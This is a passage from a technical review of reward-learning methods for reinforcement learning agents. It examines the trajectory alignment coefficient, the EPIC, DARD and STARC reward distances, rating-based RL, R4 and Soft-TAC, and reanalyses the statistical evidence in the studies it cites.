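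In 11 of the 12 pairs that people chose between, one reward function trained agents to an average final score of at least 29, and the other to less than 2. The study therefore shows that TAC can help people avoid a reward function that fails almost completely, but it gives little evidence on whether a TAC of 0.8 is better than one of 0.7. The ranking and the right answers also came from the same task score, which would not be the case with a human expert.

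### Tuning a reward for Lunar Lander

In the 2026 study, Muslimani and colleagues set a harder task and used a human rater. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a simulation of landing a spacecraft between two flags, and chose the better clip in each pair. Eleven other practitioners then tried to match these preferences by setting eight weights in a reward function, for things such as distance from the pad, tilt, engine use and crashing. They could watch 15 of the labelled pairs.

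Six participants saw their reward function's TAC after every change, and five did not. Both groups saw each clip's return under their current weights, so the second group could have counted the agreements themselves. The study therefore tests whether a summary score helps people who can already see the returns.

The researchers trained agents on each participant's final reward function and ran 125 test landings. The average landing-pad success rate was 0.63 with TAC and 0.20 without it. Average workload was about 30% lower with TAC (2.8 versus 4.1). Tuning remained slow in both groups, averaging 44 adjustments with TAC and 50 without.

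| TAC of final reward function | Landing-pad success rate | Participant saw TAC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0 | No |
| 0.41 | 0 | No |
| 0.42 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.61 | 0 | No |
| 0.62 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 0.64 | 0.99 | No |
| 0.68 | 0 | No |
| 0.73 | 0.17 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 0.76 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 0.81 | 0.99 | Yes |

Eleven people are too few to establish the size of the benefit, or even to be confident that there is one. The reported p-value for the difference in success is 0.042, but it comes from a one-sided test, which can only detect a benefit from TAC. Doubling it for a two-sided test gives about 0.083, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The average of 0.20 without TAC comes entirely from one participant, whose reward function succeeded 99% of the time; the other four scored zero. If one of those four had done equally well, the one-sided p-value would have been about 0.13. The group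 with TAC also rated itself slightly more experienced at designing rewards. That difference was not significant either, but a study this small could easily miss a real one.

All three reward functions with a TAC below 0.5 failed completely, and the three with a TAC of at least 0.75 did fairly well or very well. TAC was a poor guide to performance between 0.6 and 0.75. Two functions in this range had the same weights for distance, leg contact, crashing and safe landing. Agents trained with the function that had a TAC of 0.62 always landed on the pad, while agents trained with the one that had a TAC of 0.68 never did. The second function also penalized engine use and penalized tilting more heavily. These differences hardly changed how the functions ordered recorded clips, but they may have greatly affected an agent that was still learning to fly.

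The same paper also smooths TAC into a loss function, called Soft-TAC, for training reward models.

### Comparing two reward functions directly

When the true reward function is known, researchers usually train a policy on the learned reward and measure its return under the true one. A low return may mean that the learned reward is wrong, or only that training failed. A high return can also be misleading. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst option.

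One can also measure the distance between the two reward functions without training a policy. The three main distances use similar steps. They first put each function into a standard form that removes shaping (canonicalising), then remove differences in scale (normalising), and then compare the results. Subtracting one raw function from the other doesn't work, because multiplying a reward function by 100 changes its values greatly without changing which policies are best. A function with tiny values is also numerically close to its negative, even though the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

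**EPIC.** The first of the three is the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, from the paper by Gleave and colleagues. It replaces each reward function $R$ with

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\bar R(s')-\bar R(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\bar R(S)],$$

where $\bar R(x)$ is the average reward for taking a random action in state $x$ and landing in an independently drawn random state. The last term averages $\bar R$ over random states $S$. The researcher chooses the distributions of states and actions. Suppose a designer shapes $R$ with a potential $\Phi$ whose average over the drawn states is $m$. The first term changes by $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. The other three change by $\gamma^2m-\gamma\Phi(s')$, by $\Phi(s)-\gamma m$ and by $\gamma m-\gamma^2m$. The four changes add up to zero, so a reward function and its shaped version have the same standard form.

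EPIC then samples transitions from a "coverage distribution" and calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so the rewards need no separate step to normalise their scale.

The distance limits how much return a policy can lose. If $R_A$ is the true reward and $R_B$ the learned one, the best policy for $R_B$ falls short of the best policy for $R_A$ by at most

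$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

Here $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the typical size of the true rewards, and $K$ is the largest ratio of a transition's probability under either optimal policy to its probability under the coverage distribution. The bound is loose. If every true reward is 1 or −1 and $\gamma=0.99$, discounted returns lie between −100 and 100, so no policy's return can be more than 200 below the optimum. Even with $K=1$, the bound reaches 200 at an EPIC distance of 0.125, and at larger distances it exceeds the greatest possible loss.

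**DARD.** EPIC's formula pairs states at random, so it asks for the reward of moving between states that no action connects. A learned reward model has never trained on such transitions, and its predictions for them can be arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) proposes the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, which draws next states from the environment's own transition rule:

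$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde R(s')-\tilde R(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(S',A,S'')].$$

Here $\tilde R(x)$ is the average reward for taking a random action in state $x$, with the next state determined by the environment's dynamics. In the last term, $A$ is a random action, $S'$ is a state that can follow $s$, and $S''$ is one that can follow $s'$. The last step is the same as in EPIC. DARD stays closer to the training data than EPIC does, but it requires knowledge of the dynamics and assumes that they will not change much after the evaluation. The problem it addresses is smaller for reward models that take only the current state and action as input, because the next state has no effect on their predictions. Most reward models for simulated robots are of this kind, though unfamiliar combinations of state and action can still cause errors.

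*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) criticises both EPIC and DARD. DARD has no bound on lost return, and its last term can still include impossible transitions, because $S''$ need not be reachable from $S'$, so DARD can report a difference between two rewards that are identical on every transition an agent can make. EPIC's bound depends on the size of the rewards, but it should depend on how much returns vary between policies. If rewards are large but all policies earn nearly the same return, a loss that is small relative to the rewards may be most of the gap between the best and worst policies.

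STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances. One member standardises a reward function with

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S')-V^{\pi}(s)+\gamma V^{\pi}(S')\right],$$

where $\pi$ is any fixed policy, $V^{\pi}$ is the expected return from a state when following it, and $S'$ is drawn from the real dynamics. The result is how much better or worse it is to take action $a$ once and then follow $\pi$ than to follow $\pi$ from the start. This removes shaping, and it also removes differences in how a reward is spread over possible next states when the average is the same. STARC then divides the result by its overall size and measures the distance between the two normalised functions.

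Skalse and colleagues prove bounds in both directions. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be a policy's expected returns under the true and the learned reward. If the learned reward rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$, then switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ costs at most

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\leq U\left(\max_{\pi}J_1(\pi)-\min_{\pi}J_1(\pi)\right)d(R_1,R_2)$$

for some constant $U$. There is also always a pair of policies for which the cost is at least a smaller constant times the same quantity. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, and the distance is zero exactly when both rewards put all policies in the same order. The result covers any two policies, which suits online learning, where the policy is seldom the best possible one. The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, which rules out the robot tasks.

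The researchers compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation between distance and lost return was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the comparable version of STARC. The results were less precise on Reacher, where they had to estimate the distance from samples. The true reward and a shaped copy of it should have a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90 on a scale where opposites are 2 apart. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The estimates were in the right order, so they could rank reward models, but a single value would have been hard to interpret.

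### Why these distances don't work with human raters

EPIC, DARD and STARC take two reward functions as input. If the rater is simulated, the second function is the benchmark reward, but a human rater provides only answers to comparisons, not a reward function. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks.

"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" suggests two ways to use EPIC when the true reward is unknown. One is to train a proxy reward on a very large set of human labels and measure other models against it. Because EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, a model's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the proxy plus the proxy's distance from the true reward. With human raters, however, the proxy's distance from the true reward is also unknown. The other is to train reward models with different methods or data and look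 for clusters, since a result that several methods reach is more likely to be correct. As with an ensemble, though, the models can agree and still be wrong. The measures that remain usable with human raters are accuracy, held-out loss and TAC.

### How the choice of pairs changes the score

Each of these measures is an average over some set of behaviour, and a different set can give a very different result. Skalse and colleagues point out that good results on a test set show only that a reward model is accurate on similar data, and that training a policy on the reward moves behaviour away from that data.

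**Old and current behaviour.** Suppose a walker's run has produced 1,000 labelled pairs, of which 900 show early falls and 100 show the current policy taking steps. The reward model orders 95% of the early pairs correctly but only 60% of the current ones. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%, for a TAC of 0.83, but its TAC is only 0.2 on the behaviour the policy is now trying to improve. Measuring only current behaviour can also mislead, because the policy's clips become more alike as it settles down. They are then harder to tell apart, so accuracy can fall even if the reward model hasn't become worse. Scoring each version of the model on a fixed reference set as well as on fresh clips would help to distinguish a worse model from harder comparisons.

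A reward model can get a high score by ordering only the obvious pairs correctly. In the Hungry-Thirsty study, four of the 12 trajectories had low scores, four medium and four high, so 48 of the 66 possible pairs compare trajectories from different groups. A reward function that ordered all 48 correctly and guessed at random within each group would be expected to get 57 pairs right. That would give it an accuracy of 86% and a TAC of 0.73, although it could not distinguish one good trajectory from another. Improving an already good policy requires that distinction. Conversely, selecting queries on which an ensemble disagrees makes the labelled pairs harder than average, so accuracy on them will tend to understate agreement on ordinary behaviour.

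Muslimani and colleagues checked how many trajectories a reliable score requires. They calculated TAC for 54 reward functions on small sets of trajectories and compared the results with scores from a set of 1,200. The average rank correlation was 0.83 for sets of 12, 0.93 for 25 and 0.98 for 100. All the sets came from the same mixture of low-, medium- and high-scoring trajectories, so the test shows how much chance affects a small sample, but not how reliable the score is when the mixture is unlike the behaviour of interest.

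**Rare but serious errors.** Accuracy and TAC count every pair equally, but training moves a policy towards whatever has the highest predicted reward. If a reward model orders 100 trajectories perfectly except that it puts the worst one first, it gets 99 of the 4,950 pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 98% and its TAC is 0.96. A policy that learned to produce the trajectory the model ranks first would still produce the worst one.

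Distances between reward functions can also miss errors in states that the sampled transitions rarely reach. To test this, Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze task. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way state, where it is higher than the reward at the real goal. The EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.017 with transitions from a random policy and 0.00005 with transitions from an expert, because neither policy went near the false goal often enough to reveal it. With a mixture of the two policies, which got around the maze's wall and then wandered, the distance was 0.397.

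A reward model's agreement with raters on the pairs it trained on shows mainly that the network is large enough to fit them. Holding out pairs at random may not be enough if the same clips appear in many pairs. For one experiment, Muslimani and colleagues converted people's ratings of Reacher clips into comparisons, and one person's 159 ratings became 10,103 pairs, with each clip in about 127 of them. If a tenth of these pairs were held out at random, nearly every clip in the test set would also be in the training set, and a network could do well by memorising one total reward for each clip. Holding out whole clips, along with every pair that contains them, avoids this.

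Online learning allows a held-out test without extra labels. When a new batch of answers arrives, the software can score the current reward model on them before adding them to the training data. The clips are recent, and the model has not yet trained on their labels. At least some of the queries have to be chosen at random for the score to represent the policy's ordinary behaviour.

### What to report

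An agreement score is hard to interpret unless readers know whether people or a script labelled the pairs, which versions of the policy produced the clips, how the researchers chose the pairs, how long the clips were, and whether the model had trained on any of them. For TAC, readers also need the discount factor. A reward of 1 now is worth more than a reward of 1.5 100 steps later if $\gamma=0.99$, but less if there is no discount, so the discount factor can change which of two trajectories ranks higher.

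The number of pairs determines how precise the score is. With 100 independent pairs and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, or 0.08 on the TAC scale. Pairs that share clips are less informative, so the error is larger. Rater mistakes also limit the score. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, even a perfect reward model will score only about 90%, so an accuracy of 88% could be close to the best possible result. Asking raters to judge some pairs twice gives a rough estimate of this limit.

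Reporting the four counts behind the score also helps, because readers can then work out accuracy or TAC and see how much of the difference between them is due to ties. Suppose a person compares 200 random pairs of new clips from the current policy and calls 10 of them equal. The reward model orders 150 of the other pairs the same way and 40 the opposite way. Its accuracy is 79% on the pairs that the person ordered, and its TAC is $110/\sqrt{190\times 200}=0.56$.

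## Loss functions built on rank order

The cross-entropy loss depends on how far apart the predicted totals are, so training can lower it without correcting any wrongly ordered pairs. Several newer losses use the order of the clips more directly. Of these, rating-based RL and R4 use ratings of single clips as labels, and Soft-TAC uses comparisons.

### Sorting ratings into bins

In rating-based RL, a rater watches one clip at a time and puts it in a class, such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adds up the predicted rewards over each clip and rescales the totals so that the lowest in the labelled data is 0 and the highest is 1. It then divides this range into one bin per class.

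The number of clips a rater puts in each category determines the edges of the bins. Suppose a rater calls three clips bad, five neutral and two good. The software sorts the ten rescaled totals and puts the first boundary halfway between the third and fourth, and the second halfway between the eighth and ninth. Each bin then holds as many clips as the rater put in that category, but they may not be the same clips. *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes rescaling the totals within each training batch, in which case a clip's value also depends on the other clips in the batch.

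If $x$ is a clip's rescaled total and class $i$ has the bin from $B_i$ to $B_{i+1}$, the probability that the rater chooses class $i$ is

$$Q_i(x)=\frac{e^{-k(x-B_i)(x-B_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(x-B_j)(x-B_{j+1})}}.$$

The product in the exponent is negative inside the bin and positive outside it, so the class whose bin contains $x$ gets the highest probability. The constant $k$ sets how sharply the probabilities change. The loss on a clip is $-\log Q_i(x)$, where $i$ is the class the rater chose.

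This loss affects where clips fall within a bin as well as which bin they fall in. White and colleagues illustrate the formula with five equal bins and $k=30$. With these values, a clip that the rater put in the middle class has a loss of 0.48 at $x=0.5$, the centre of the bin, and 0.72 at $x=0.59$, which is still inside the bin. Training therefore pulls all the clips in a middle class towards the same total, even if the rater would have ranked some above others. For the lowest and highest classes, the formula pulls clips towards 0 and 1 instead.

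*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) objects that cross-entropy treats the classes as unrelated, although a rating of 3 is closer to 4 than to 1. The objection is only partly right for this formula, because every class probability depends on the same number $x$. In the example, the loss on the clip rated in the middle class is 1.68 if the model puts the clip at the centre of the next class up and 5.07 if it puts the clip two classes up.

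### How well the binned ratings worked

White and colleagues tested rating-based RL against comparison-based RL on two simulated robots, Walker and Quadruped, with a script supplying the labels during policy training. Rating-based RL did better on Walker with five or six rating classes, and on Quadruped with two or three. Adding classes improved the results on Walker but worsened them on Quadruped. The researchers suspect that evenly spaced class boundaries suited Quadruped badly. In another test, one of the researchers rated clips of HalfCheetah using between two and eight classes. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight.

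They also recruited 20 people with no experience of the tasks. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing them, in random order, while the policy trained. Seven people worked on HalfCheetah, seven on Swimmer and six on a Hopper backflip. On average they gave 14.03 ratings or 8.7 comparisons per minute, so a comparison took 62% longer than a rating. But each comparison involved two clips, so people got through more clips per minute when comparing.

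The ratings in this study had only two classes, so one rating conveyed no more information than one comparison, but policies trained on ratings still did about as well as those trained on comparisons or better. One participant's ratings on HalfCheetah led to a final score below −10, while most other runs scored above 20. Ratings had a clearer advantage among the three best participants, but this is weak evidence because those participants were selected by their results. Participants found comparisons more demanding, although they said they liked both methods equally.

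### R4 and squared error on ranks

Kharyal and colleagues designed R4, short for Ranked Return Regression for RL, to use the order of the classes without bins. R4 takes one rated clip from each class, computes the clips' predicted returns and ranks them from 0 upwards. If the reward model agrees with the rater, each clip's rank equals its rating. The loss is the mean squared difference:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{rMSE}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\rho_i-c_i\right)^2,$$

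where $n$ is the number of classes, $\rho_i$ is the rank of clip $i$ and $c_i$ is its rating.

For example, suppose a rater gave three clips ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The second clip is in the right place, and the other two are each one place off. The loss is

$$\frac{(0-1)^2+(2-2)^2+(1-0)^2}{3}=\frac23.$$

A single draw of clips gives a noisy estimate, so R4 averages the loss over 64 draws at each update. The loss never compares two clips from the same class, so the model can give them different returns.

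Ordinary ranks can't be used to train a neural network by gradient descent. A small change in a predicted return leaves the ranks unchanged unless one clip overtakes another, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. R4 uses soft ranks, which change continuously with the predicted returns. It takes them from *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (Blondel, Teboul and colleagues, 2020).

The possible rankings of three clips are the six orderings of 0, 1 and 2. Plotted in three dimensions, they form the corners of a flat hexagon. The corresponding shape for any number of clips is called a permutahedron. The method divides the predicted returns by a constant $\lambda$, the regularisation strength, and finds the closest point of the permutahedron. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (2026) explains that this projection selects ranks that follow the order of the inputs. *XicorAttention* (2025), which applies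 the same method to time series, notes that soft ranks approach ordinary ranks as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero.

With two clips, the permutahedron is just a line segment. If the first clip's predicted return exceeds the second's by $d$, its soft rank is

$$\rho_1=\frac12+\frac{d}{2\lambda}\qquad\text{for } -\lambda<d<\lambda,$$

and it is exactly 0 or 1 outside that range. At $\lambda=1$, the value in R4's experiments, a difference of 0.4 gives soft ranks of 0.7 and 0.3. A difference of 3 gives 1 and 0, and a slightly larger or smaller difference gives the same ranks, so the gradient is zero.

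The zero gradient is harmless if the order is right, but if the order is wrong, that draw gives R4 no signal to correct it. A new network usually predicts similar returns for all clips, so this should seldom be a problem at the start of training. R4 also penalises large rewards, which tends to bring predicted returns closer together. In practice, R4 seems fairly insensitive to $\lambda$. On Inverted Double Pendulum, a balancing task, 83% of runs with $\lambda$ between 0.065 and 1 learned a successful policy.

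### What the theory of R4 guarantees

Kharyal and colleagues assume that the rater has a fixed reward function and sorts clips into classes by their return under it, without mistakes. They also assume that the reward model can represent that function and that the ranking step produces exact ranks.

Under these assumptions, a reward function minimises R4's loss if and only if it gives every clip a higher return than any clip in a lower class. If the classes are in the right order, every draw produces ranks equal to the ratings, so the loss is zero. Conversely, if the loss is zero on every draw, the ranks always equal the ratings. Any two clips from different classes can appear in the same draw, so every such pair must be in the right order.

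The researchers call the set of solutions complete because it contains every reward function that fits the ratings, and minimal because it contains no others. Rating-based RL lacks this property because its pull towards the middle of each bin can exclude the rater's true reward function, for example if all the true returns in a class lie slightly above the midpoint.

The guarantee applies only to labelled clips, not to new behaviour, and it doesn't cover the order of clips within a class. It gives R4 a smaller advantage over cross-entropy trained on comparisons than over rating-based RL. If the comparisons are error-free, each wrongly ordered pair adds at least $\ln 2=0.693$ to the cross-entropy loss, so a total loss below 0.693 also guarantees that every pair is in the right order.

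The assumption of exact ranks conflicts with training because soft ranks stop providing a gradient once they become exact. A second theorem therefore allows each soft rank to differ from its exact rank by up to about 0.41 with four classes and 0.31 with ten. Even this relaxed assumption fails when two clips have nearly equal predicted returns, because their soft ranks are then about half a place from their exact ranks.

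The researchers also examine the effect of mistaken ratings. For a given clip, the expected squared error is lowest when the rank equals the clip's average rating. Random mistakes therefore need not change the learned order, as long as better clips still get higher ratings on average. This analysis doesn't account for mistakes changing the class from which R4 draws a clip.

An offline test on Inverted Double Pendulum supports the result. The researchers moved a share of simulated ratings up or down by one class. R4 with 80% of the ratings changed performed about as well as rating-based RL with 10% changed.

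### R4 with online feedback

The main online test used six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. A script rated clips by their benchmark return during policy training. Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with rating-based RL and three methods that learn from simulated comparisons: PEBBLE; SURF, which adds data augmentation; and QPA, which selects clips close to the current policy's behaviour. They ran each method five times per task. The table shows average final returns.

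| Task | R4 | Rating-based RL | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
| Walker-stand | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| Cheetah-run | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| Quadruped-walk | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Quadruped-run | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid-stand | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

The researchers report that R4 learned significantly faster than all four other methods on three tasks and reached a significantly higher final return on four tasks. They required a p-value below 0.0125 to allow for the four comparisons on each task. But in their detailed results, the differences in learning speed, measured by the area under the learning curve, meet this threshold against all four methods only on humanoid-stand.

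The p-values for final return also look too small. The reported averages and standard deviations give those p-values only with about 50 observations per method, so several measurements from each run seem to have been counted as independent. On walker-walk, the reported p-value for R4 against QPA is 0.005, but it would be about 0.4 with five observations per method and the same standard deviations. With five observations, R4 would have a significant advantage over all four methods only on humanoid-stand. R4 still has the highest average on five of the six tasks, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than the reported p-values suggest.

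Every method had the same label budget, but a comparison takes more work than a rating. A rater has to watch 2,000 clips to make 1,000 comparisons, but only 1,000 clips to give 1,000 ratings. At the speeds White and colleagues measured, the comparisons would take about 115 minutes and the ratings about 71.

However, those speeds are for ratings with two classes. On walker-walk, R4's simulated rater began with 16 classes and later used 10. One rating could therefore convey up to four bits of information at first, versus one for a comparison. People would probably need longer to sort clips this finely, and would make more mistakes than the simulated rater.

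The classes also changed during training. For the first 40 ratings on walker-walk, six of the 16 classes covered returns below 60, so the script could distinguish degrees of poor behaviour. Later, only two of the 10 classes covered that range. Kharyal and colleagues argue that people also adjust their standards as behaviour improves. But the researchers set the boundaries in advance in units of the benchmark reward, which a human rater would not know.

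R4 asked for feedback often at first and less often later. It kept the 50 most recent trajectories, sorted them by predicted return, and took a third of its samples from the top 30% and the rest from the bottom 70%. This barely favoured the top trajectories, since random choice would take 30% of samples from them. R4 favoured high predicted returns more strongly when it chose segments. From each chosen trajectory, it took either a random 50-step segment or the one with the highest predicted return, with equal probability.

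R4's schedule and sampling don't explain most of its results. When the researchers removed both, R4 did about as well on two of three tasks. Using just one was enough to maintain performance, and using both gave a small improvement. Adding them to the other methods didn't improve performance and sometimes made it worse.

### R4 with human ratings

Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 with eight people, but only with offline feedback. Participants rated clips from earlier training runs on Reacher, Hopper or both. They chose how many classes to use, and could add a class if they saw a clip worse than any before it or skip a clip if they were unsure. The researchers then trained reward models on 100 ratings from each person.

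People used between 4 and 12 classes and often gave different ratings to clips with similar benchmark returns. Their classes were also very uneven in size, and some contained a single clip. R4 takes one clip from every class, so a clip that is alone in its class appears in every draw and has far more influence than most others. A mistake in its rating could therefore have a large effect.

R4 nevertheless outperformed rating-based RL. Its average final return was −27.65 against −44.62 on Reacher (p = 0.0047), where values closer to zero are better, and 1,410 against 724 on Hopper (p = 0.0055). The study shows that R4 is a better way to use ratings than binning them. It did not include a method trained on comparisons, so it does not show whether ratings are better than comparisons.

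### Soft-TAC

Muslimani and colleagues wanted to train a reward model to maximise TAC directly. Without ties, a pair's contribution to TAC jumps from −1 to 1 when the model's ranking of that pair becomes correct, so TAC has no useful gradient.

Soft-TAC replaces the jump with the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth curve that rises from −1 to 1. If $\Delta$ is the predicted return of the first clip minus that of the second, and $y$ is 1 when the rater prefers the first clip and −1 otherwise, the loss is

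$$\mathcal L_{\text{Soft-TAC}}=1-\mathbb E\left[y\tanh(\alpha\Delta)\right].$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how quickly the curve rises. As $\alpha$ grows, the average approaches TAC. The formula has no label for ties, and the researchers discarded pairs with equal ratings in their experiments.

If the model predicts returns of 2.0 for the first clip and 1.0 for the second, and $\alpha=1$, then $\tanh(1)=0.762$. The loss is 0.238 if the rater prefers the first clip and 1.762 if the rater prefers the second. The loss for a pair can't exceed 2, however wrong the model is.

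With $\alpha=1$, the loss on a pair is twice the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the rejected clip when the predicted rewards are doubled. Cross-entropy uses the logarithm of a probability instead, so it has no upper limit.

### When the model is badly wrong

The losses differ most in how they respond to large errors. The table gives the size of each loss's gradient with respect to the difference in predicted return. The first column is the return of the clip the rater preferred minus that of the other. The R4 values are for two classes and $\lambda=1$.

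| Difference | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with 10% random answers | R4 | Soft-TAC, $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.347 | 0.25 | 0.786 |
| −0.5 | 0.622 | 0.543 | 0.75 | 0.786 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.601 | 0 | 0.071 |
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.107 | 0 | 0.0002 |

The losses have different scales, so the change down each column matters most. When the model is wrong by 5 units, the cross-entropy gradient is near its maximum, the Soft-TAC gradient is almost zero, and the R4 gradient is zero.

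A small gradient is useful if the label is a mistake. Muslimani and colleagues illustrate this with five items whose features run from 0 to 4, where the reward is the feature times one learned weight. Four comparisons correctly favour the higher feature, and one wrongly favours 2 over 4. With cross-entropy, the wrong label's gradient stays at about 1.5. This roughly cancels the gradients from the four correct labels, which are 0.3 to 0.4 each, so the weight settles at a low value. With Soft-TAC, the wrong label's gradient falls to about 0.0006 and the weight reaches 2.3.

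Cross-entropy still ranks the five items correctly in this example, because its loss is lowest at a weight of about 0.5 and any positive weight gives the correct order. The mistaken label changes only the size of the rewards, though with a more flexible model it could change their order too.

A small gradient is harmful when the label is right and the reward model is wrong. Suppose the model has learned to reward fast movement, and the policy learns a quick hop that raters dislike. If the model scores the hop 5 units above a proper walk, a rater's correct label has almost no effect under Soft-TAC. It would take about 5,500 such labels to match the gradient from one label on a pair the model scores equally. A difference of 5 over a 50-step clip is only 0.1 per step, so errors this large could be common.

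Online learning is especially prone to this problem because it refits a reward model that already makes strong predictions and relies on new labels to correct them. A smaller $\alpha$ would help. At $\alpha=0.1$, a pair that is wrong by 5 units still gets 79% of the gradient of a tied pair, but mistaken labels would also have more influence. Starting each refit from new random weights might also help. Muslimani and colleagues kept $\alpha$ at 1 in all their experiments, so they provide no evidence on how to choose it.

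### What the theory of Soft-TAC guarantees

Soft-TAC has a completeness and minimality theorem much like R4's. The theorem assumes that the labels contain no mistakes and that the model can represent at least one reward function that orders every labelled pair correctly. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the functions that minimise the loss are exactly those that order every pair correctly.

A second theorem shows that, in the limit of large $\alpha$, the same reward function minimises the expected loss whether or not some labels are wrong. This holds as long as each pair's chance of a wrong label is below one half. The chance can vary between pairs, which fits the fact that people make more mistakes on similar clips.

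The theorem depends on the loss being symmetric, meaning that for any prediction, the losses under the two possible labels add up to a constant, here $(1-\tanh\alpha\Delta)+(1+\tanh\alpha\Delta)=2$. If a label is wrong 30% of the time, then in the limit, ordering the pair correctly has an expected loss of $0.7\times0+0.3\times2=0.6$, while reversing it has an expected loss of 1.4. The correct order has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of a wrong label is below one half. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, so this argument does not apply to it.

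The theorem applies only if some reward function would order every pair correctly given clean labels. It also concerns the average over all possible pairs and labels, whereas in a limited set, mistakes can outnumber correct answers on some kind of behaviour. In the limit of large $\alpha$, the loss turns back into a step with no useful gradient. At $\alpha=1$ the loss is still symmetric, but the proof requires it to reach zero, which is impossible for any reward function with finite returns. The theorem therefore helps to explain why Soft-TAC might resist mistaken labels, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained version will.

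### Soft-TAC with human labels

Muslimani and colleagues compared Soft-TAC with ordinary cross-entropy, using the same reward model and policy training for both. All the Soft-TAC experiments used offline feedback, so they don't test how the method handles errors that appear as the policy changes.

On Lunar Lander, they learned the eight reward weights from the 148 comparisons one of the researchers had made for their earlier user study. Over ten runs, agents landed on the pad 70% of the time with Soft-TAC and 50% with cross-entropy. The results varied so much between runs that the difference was not significant ($p=0.29$).

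For Reacher and Hopper, the researchers converted the human ratings from the R4 study into comparisons and trained separate reward models for each person. The average return on Reacher was −23.26 with Soft-TAC and −30.58 with cross-entropy, while training on the benchmark reward gave −3.46. Soft-TAC did better for six of the seven people, but one of them accounts for most of the gap. Without that person, the average advantage falls from 7.3 to 3.2. The reported p-value of 0.055 is one-sided, and the two-sided value is about 0.11.

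On Hopper, Soft-TAC averaged 1,010.92 and cross-entropy 991.20, a negligible difference ($p=0.401$). Soft-TAC did better for three people and worse for three. Both averages are close to what Hopper would score by standing still, so neither shows that the agents learned to hop forward. Training on the benchmark reward gave 2,540.21.

The R4 study and the Soft-TAC study used ratings from the same people, which allows a rough comparison of all four losses.

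| Loss | Labels from each person | Reacher | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating-based RL | 100 ratings | −44.62 | 724 |
| R4 | 100 ratings | −27.65 | 1,410 |
| Cross-entropy | Comparisons from 113 to 159 ratings | −30.58 | 991 |
| Soft-TAC | Comparisons from 113 to 159 ratings | −23.26 | 1,011 |

Cross-entropy on converted ratings did better than rating-based RL on both tasks, and on Reacher it came close to R4. This suggests that much of R4's advantage over rating-based RL could come from dropping the bins, whatever loss replaces them. On Hopper, R4 scored well above the other methods, even though it used fewer ratings. The two studies also used different networks and scored policies differently, so the table cannot show how much of any difference is due to the loss.

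### Soft-TAC in Gran Turismo 7

Muslimani and colleagues also tested Soft-TAC in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing simulator. They first tried to learn a reward for fast driving from 1,429 comparisons, which were made by a script that chose the shorter lap time rather than by people. They learned only the weight on progress along the track and kept the rest of the reward function fixed.

Across 552 cars, the average best lap took 270.7 seconds with Soft-TAC, 277.7 with cross-entropy and 276.0 with the default reward. On average, about 1, 11 and 5 cars, respectively, failed to complete a lap in time. These differences were significant, and Soft-TAC also gave the fastest laps on a second track that was not used to collect labels.

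Soft-TAC's advantage here comes mostly from the larger weight it learned for progress, which averaged 7.2, compared with 0.48 for cross-entropy. The two learned rewards ordered pairs almost equally well, with a TAC of 0.97 for Soft-TAC and 0.965 for cross-entropy. As in the five-item example, large gradients from a few wrongly ordered pairs kept the cross-entropy weight low. Because the other weights were fixed, a low weight on progress made speed less important relative to everything else. If the model had learned the whole reward function, normalising its output would have removed any difference in overall scale.

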